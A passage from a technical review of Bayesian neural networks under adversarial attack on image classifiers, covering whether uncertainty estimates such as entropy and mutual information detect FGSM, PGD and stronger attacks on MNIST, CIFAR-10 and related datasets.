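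Feng and colleagues also have a theoretical objection. Once attacked images replace the real ones, the result no longer approximates the posterior given the real data, so its uncertainty estimates lose their usual justification. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* offers a way around this by making the attacker part of the statistical model. It assumes that each training label came from an unseen attacked version of the image, and it describes the attack by a probability distribution $p(x'\mid x, w)$. Bayes' rule then gives

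$$p(w\mid D) \;\propto\; p(w)\prod_i \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(x'\mid x_i,w)}\bigl[p(y_i\mid x', w)\bigr]$$

This is a proper posterior, though for a different model from the one without an attacker. Standard adversarial training is the special case in which the distribution puts all its probability on one worst-case attack and the model keeps only the single best set of weights. The framework also reveals a fault in Bayesian adversarial learning, another method from 2018. That method alternates between drawing weights and attacked data from two conditional distributions, but no joint distribution is compatible with both.

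Averaging over attacks puts less pressure on the network to withstand the worst attack than worst-case training does. If two possible attacks leave the correct class with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the averaged version has a loss of $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$, while worst-case training has a loss of $-\log 0.1 = 2.30$. But the framework's experiments suggest that averaging can protect against kinds of attack that were absent from training.

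The framework can also work at prediction time. It treats the incoming image as possibly attacked, infers which clean images could have produced it and averages the predictions for those. The simplest form compares each new image with the entire training set, once for every sampled network, and requires the probability that a given attack would turn one image into another. No formula for that probability exists for an iterative attack such as PGD. The framework's practical version therefore does the work during training instead.

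To measure what Bayesian averaging adds to adversarial training, an experimenter would have to train a Bayesian network and a single network of the same design on the same attacks, then compare their robustness, attacking the Bayesian network's predictive mean. The closest evidence comes from ordinary ensembles. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 tests on CIFAR-10, averaging four adversarially trained networks raised robust accuracy by only about three percentage points.

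## Whether uncertainty estimates reveal an attacked input

A wrong answer does less harm if the model also reports high uncertainty, because a person or a backup system can then take over. Bayesian networks and ensembles don't withstand strong attacks, but they could still be useful if they reported higher uncertainty on attacked images than on clean ones. They usually do under FGSM, but under PGD, most of the Bayesian networks that researchers have tested report lower uncertainty on the attacked images.

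### Two measures of doubt

A model's total uncertainty is the entropy of its average prediction. It is the sum of data uncertainty and mutual information, which comes from disagreement among the networks. For example, if there are two classes and two networks give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the total uncertainty is 0.673, of which 0.468 is data uncertainty and 0.205 is mutual information.

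Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, argued that mutual information is a better sign of an attack than entropy. An ambiguous digit has high entropy even when nobody has attacked it, but its mutual information is low. To show the difference, they blended pairs of MNIST digits in two ways, by averaging the pixels and by using a generative model to produce plausible digits between the two. Entropy rose in the middle of both blends, while mutual information peaked only for the averaged pixels, which don't look like real digits.

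An attacker can suppress both measures at once, however. Data uncertainty is never negative, so mutual information can't exceed the total entropy:

$$0 \le I \le H(\bar p)$$

If an attack makes a two-class model 98% confident in the wrong class, the entropy is 0.098, compared with a maximum of 0.693, and the mutual information is at most 0.098.

The model is uncertain, with an entropy near 0.69, when an attack stops just past the decision boundary, but the entropy falls to 0.06 if the attack continues until the model is 99% confident in the wrong answer.

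### Refusing the most uncertain inputs

In selective prediction, a model answers when its uncertainty is below a threshold and refuses otherwise. To score this, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, refused the most uncertain 0% to 99% in steps of one percentage point, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images across those steps.

Suppose the model classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked one wrongly. Its accuracy is 50% before it refuses anything. A perfect detector refuses all the attacked images first, so accuracy reaches 100% once it has refused half the images. Feng and colleagues treat this rise as a straight line, which gives an average of 75% over the first half of the range and 100% over the second, for a score of 87.5. Random refusal scores 50, and the worst detector, which refuses all the clean images first, scores 12.5.

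The rise isn't quite a straight line, because each refusal also shrinks the set of images that remain. With 100 clean and 100 attacked images, a perfect detector that has refused 50 leaves 100 correct answers out of 150, or 67%, where the straight line gives 75%. If $r$ is the share refused, the exact best score is

$$\int_0^{1/2}\frac{1/2}{1-r}\,dr + \frac12 = \frac{1+\ln 2}{2} \approx 84.7\%$$

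and the exact worst score is about 15.3%. Some of the published scores are almost exactly at this lower limit.

### Dropout as an alarm

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) ran each image through a dropout network 50 times and measured how much the outputs varied. They attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. Smith and Gal later showed that this variance is the first term in a series for the mutual information, so the two measures should behave alike. The table gives the percentage of images whose variance was higher after the attack.

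| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2 | 74.7 |
| Iterative, stopping at the first error | 99.2 | 83.4 |
| Iterative, continuing well past the first error | 60.7 | 4.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.5 | 92.9 |

The two iterative attacks use the same gradient steps and differ only in when they stop. On CIFAR-10, when the attack continued past the first misclassification, almost every image lost the high uncertainty that could have revealed the attack, as the entropy calculation predicts. This was an early sign of how uncertainty would behave under PGD.

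Feinman and colleagues also measured how close an image's internal features were to those of training images in the predicted class. This density estimate dropped for 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images on which the variance had failed. They combined the two measures in a detector and scored it by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random unattacked one (0.5 is chance). Across all the attacks, the detector scored 0.93 on MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10. They had trained it on examples of the same attacks, so these scores don't show how it would handle a new attack.

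Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors, including the dropout measure and the density estimate separately. On MNIST, the dropout measure detected 96% of images made with FGSM or another simple attack, with fewer than 1% false alarms. When their own stronger attack was not designed to evade the detector, the dropout measure still detected 75% of the attacked images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The density estimate failed on CIFAR-10 even against this version of the attack, because 80% of the attacked images had a higher density than the originals.

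They then attacked the classifier and the dropout detector together. Their first attempt combined the two into a single objective, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced this to the objective, whose scale varied so much that gradient descent worked poorly. After redesigning their objectives, they defeated all ten detectors. An evaluator who stopped after the first attempt would have reported a 60% detection rate that resulted from a badly designed attack.

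Carlini and Wagner also warn against relying on MNIST. One of the other detectors worked there only because the border pixels of ordinary digits are almost always black, while those of attacked digits are slightly brighter. Bayesian neural networks may benefit from the same property of MNIST, because the networks sampled from them could disagree as soon as an attack brightens those pixels.

### Rising doubt under FGSM

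Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, tested four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST, including Monte Carlo dropout and standard variational inference. They computed FGSM from the average prediction of 100 sampled networks, which is the correct target for a model that averages. As the perturbation grew, accuracy fell and uncertainty rose on all three measures: entropy, mutual information and the share of sampled networks whose predictions differed from the majority. Uncertainty also rose when the attack was computed on a separate, ordinary network.

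Random noise raised uncertainty much as the attack did, so high uncertainty doesn't distinguish an attacked image from a noisy one. That matters little if the aim is only to refuse unreliable inputs. A bigger weakness is that some of the networks were very confident on images of pure noise whose pixels had the same average brightness and spread as MNIST digits. Rawat and colleagues suggested building a detector in future work. They tested only single-step attacks, so their results support only the claim that uncertainty rises under FGSM.

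### Cats, dogs and a faulty test

Smith and Gal moved to larger photographs and stronger attacks. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with one that used dropout, and trained it to tell cats from dogs. The unattacked set included clean photographs and photographs with random noise. The table gives AUC scores at a budget of 5/255.

| Attack | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, dropout on | Mutual information, dropout on |
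|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| Iterative | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| Iterative with momentum | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 |

An AUC of 0.071 means that the attacked photograph had the lower entropy in about 93% of random pairs, so the dropout network was usually more certain about attacked photographs than unattacked ones. Only mutual information seemed to help, and it worked better against the iterative attacks than against the single-step attack. On photographs where the single-step attack had changed the predicted label, its AUC was 0.497, about chance.

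Smith and Gal did not present dropout as a convincing defence. They mapped its uncertainty over artificial digits and found "holes" where the network was confident about meaningless shapes. Combining several dropout networks with different starting weights removed some of these holes.

Feng and colleagues later found faults in the code that undermine even the positive result. At prediction time, the network still normalised each batch of images with that batch's own statistics, as in training. Clean, noisy and attacked images went through in separate batches, so the normalisation could help reveal which group an image belonged to. The code also clipped the noisy images to the range 0 to 1, although their pixel values ran up to 255. This erased most of the picture and left the network with very little epistemic uncertainty about these images, which made the detector look better than it was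 because they counted as unattacked. The code also applied the softmax twice, which made the attack too weak.

After correcting these faults, Feng and colleagues found that refusing uncertain photographs no longer improved accuracy, whether they used total uncertainty or mutual information. With 40 PGD steps, refusal made accuracy worse. An even stronger attack first caused the network to misclassify photographs with dropout switched off, then lowered the full model's uncertainty. It reduced accuracy to 2% and also evaded the detector.

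### A small problem with accurate inference

*Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (Bekasov and Murray, 2018) uses a problem simple enough for accurate Bayesian inference. Each class consists of points on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, and the model is a logistic regression on the squared coordinates, trained on 1,000 points. The attacker may search the whole sphere for the point where the average prediction is most confidently wrong, so every point it considers belongs to that sphere's class.

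The table compares several ways of fitting the model. The last column shows the results for a newly drawn set of models tested on the points the attack found. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the family of sampling methods that includes HMC.

| Method | Mean probability of the correct class, ordinary points | Highest confidence in the wrong class | Same attack, new set of models |
|---|---|---|---|
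| Single model | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Ensemble trained on resampled data | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| MCMC | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| MCMC with a better prior | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

A threshold of 0.9 would reject the worst error found for MCMC while accepting most ordinary points. The ensemble would give a confident wrong answer, and so would a second ensemble trained the same way, because resampling the data reproduces the same mistake. The Laplace approximation avoids confident errors only because it assigns low confidence to every input.

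This is the best evidence that Bayesian averaging can give uncertain predictions under a strong attack, because the attack directly targeted the average prediction and could take many steps. But the conditions were unusually favourable, since the model has only about 500 weights and Bekasov and Murray designed the better prior knowing that the true boundary is a sphere. Their search was also unstable against the sampled models and may have missed worse points.

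### Detection results by attack

Feng and colleagues ran the widest test of detection on real images, with the usual perturbation budgets of 0.3, 0.1 and 8/255. Besides FGSM and 40-step PGD, they used a two-stage attack called PGD+, which takes 40 steps to lower accuracy and then another 40 to lower the model's uncertainty, within the same budget.

The "random" column in the table shows the score each model would get by refusing inputs at random, which is the average of its accuracy on clean and FGSM images. This score is above 50 because the models still classify some FGSM images correctly. For PGD, it is 49–50 for every model.

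| Data and inference method | Random, FGSM | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 60.4 | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| MNIST, dropout | 54.8 | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| MNIST, variational | 50.9 | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| MNIST, function-space | 70.6 | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 62.6 | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 55.7 | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 53.3 | 62.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 |
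| Fashion-MNIST, function-space | 58.3 | 69.6 | 30.9 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 60.3 | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10, variational | 66.0 | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| CIFAR-10, function-space | 68.7 | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

Under FGSM, refusing uncertain images beat random refusal by 9 to 29 points, which supports the earlier finding that uncertainty rises under FGSM. The comparison doesn't include a single deterministic network, whose entropy might also have risen, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from averaging.

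Under PGD, the approximate methods scored far below 50, meaning they rejected mostly clean images and kept the attacked ones. PGD only lowers the probability of the correct class, without targeting uncertainty, but after 40 steps the lost probability has usually moved to one wrong class, so the entropy is low. PGD+, which targets uncertainty directly, usually made detection even worse.

HMC on MNIST is an exception to Feng and colleagues' statement that all the methods fail. It scored 63.2 under PGD and 60.2 under PGD+, clearly better than random refusal. Its accuracy on the PGD images was only 0.6%, so the score reflects some real ability to detect its own errors. That ability is modest, covering about 10 of the 35 points between random refusal and a perfect detector. On Fashion-MNIST, HMC scored below 50 and lost its advantage over random refusal, but it remained well ahead of the other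 methods.

HMC's lead is consistent with the results on the spheres, where more accurate inference gave more appropriate uncertainty. But a better attack might lower HMC's MNIST score. PGD+ estimated the model's uncertainty from ten sampled networks per step, while the model averaged 100 networks to make its predictions. PGD+ was also slightly less effective than plain PGD against dropout on MNIST, so it doesn't always find the most damaging change.

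### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

An attacker may want to change a model's uncertainty estimate without changing its prediction. People often use Bayesian neural networks to reject images of things the networks were never trained on, such as clothing shown to a digit classifier. Feng and colleagues mixed familiar and unfamiliar images in equal numbers and altered only the unfamiliar ones, to lower the model's uncertainty about them.

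Without an attack, the models scored between 75 and 84. PGD reduced the approximate methods' scores to between 15 and 21. All three CIFAR-10 models scored about 15.3, so they ranked nearly every altered house number as more trustworthy than nearly every real CIFAR-10 image. HMC again did better, scoring 47 on MNIST and 45 on Fashion-MNIST, but still worse than random refusal. FGSM had little effect on the CIFAR-10 models, which still scored 73–78, but it lowered one Fashion-MNIST model's score to 29.

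Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, developed a more general method, which can push a model's predictions towards any target the attacker chooses. To create doubt, the attacker sets a target of equal probabilities for all classes, $G$, and looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert \bar p(x') - G \rVert_2^2$$

where $\bar p$ is the predictive mean. The gradient is twice the product of two averages over sampled networks, the remaining distance from the target and the slope of the predictive mean. Using the same samples for both would bias the estimate, so the method draws a separate set for each.

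One test used a small variational network trained on MNIST, with images of the letters A to J as unfamiliar inputs. The attack raised entropy on the digits and lowered it on the letters. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, or about 0.018 per pixel if spread evenly over 784 pixels, was enough to remove nearly all the difference between the two groups. Raising entropy was easier than lowering it. This matters because an attacker who can make a system refuse ordinary inputs can put it out of use without causing any wrong answers.

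Experiments with linear regression by Arce and colleagues suggest that a model is hard to make uncertain when its training data determine its weights well. With 1,000 training points and two unrelated inputs, small changes to the inputs couldn't raise the variance of the prediction. When the two inputs had a correlation of about 0.98, changes of the same size did raise it, because the data contained little information about what happens when the inputs move apart. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are also strongly correlated, which may help explain why image models are so easy to make uncertain, but the researchers did not test this explanation on images.

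### Detection and robust classification

Detecting an attacked image may be about as hard as classifying it correctly. Feng and colleagues report that Florian Tramèr showed in 2022 how a robust detector can be converted into a robust classifier, although the conversion takes an impractical amount of computation.

The argument is short. Suppose that for a clean image $x$, a model with a detector accepts $x$, classifies it correctly and never accepts a wrong answer anywhere within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. An attacker now moves the image to $x'$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away. The new classifier searches everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$ for an image $z$ that the detector accepts, and returns the model's answer for $z$. The search can't come back empty, because $x$ itself is within range. Whichever image it finds, the answer is correct, because

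$$\lVert z - x\rVert \le \lVert z - x'\rVert + \lVert x' - x\rVert \le \epsilon$$

A detector that works on 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 16/255 would therefore imply a classifier with at least 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. The leading entry on RobustBench reaches about 74%, so claiming such a detector would amount to claiming a large advance in robust classification, and it deserves the same scrutiny. The history of the dropout detectors supports this caution.

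The argument yields a classifier that would take too much computation to run. At 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, so an exhaustive search would cover up to about $10^{2931}$ images. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a fast, reliable detector, even if no equally fast robust classifier exists.

The argument also doesn't apply to detectors meant to catch only particular attacks, because it concerns every change within the budget. A dropout network can flag most FGSM images on MNIST without being robust to every such change. That may be enough if the attacker can take only one step and doesn't know about the detector.
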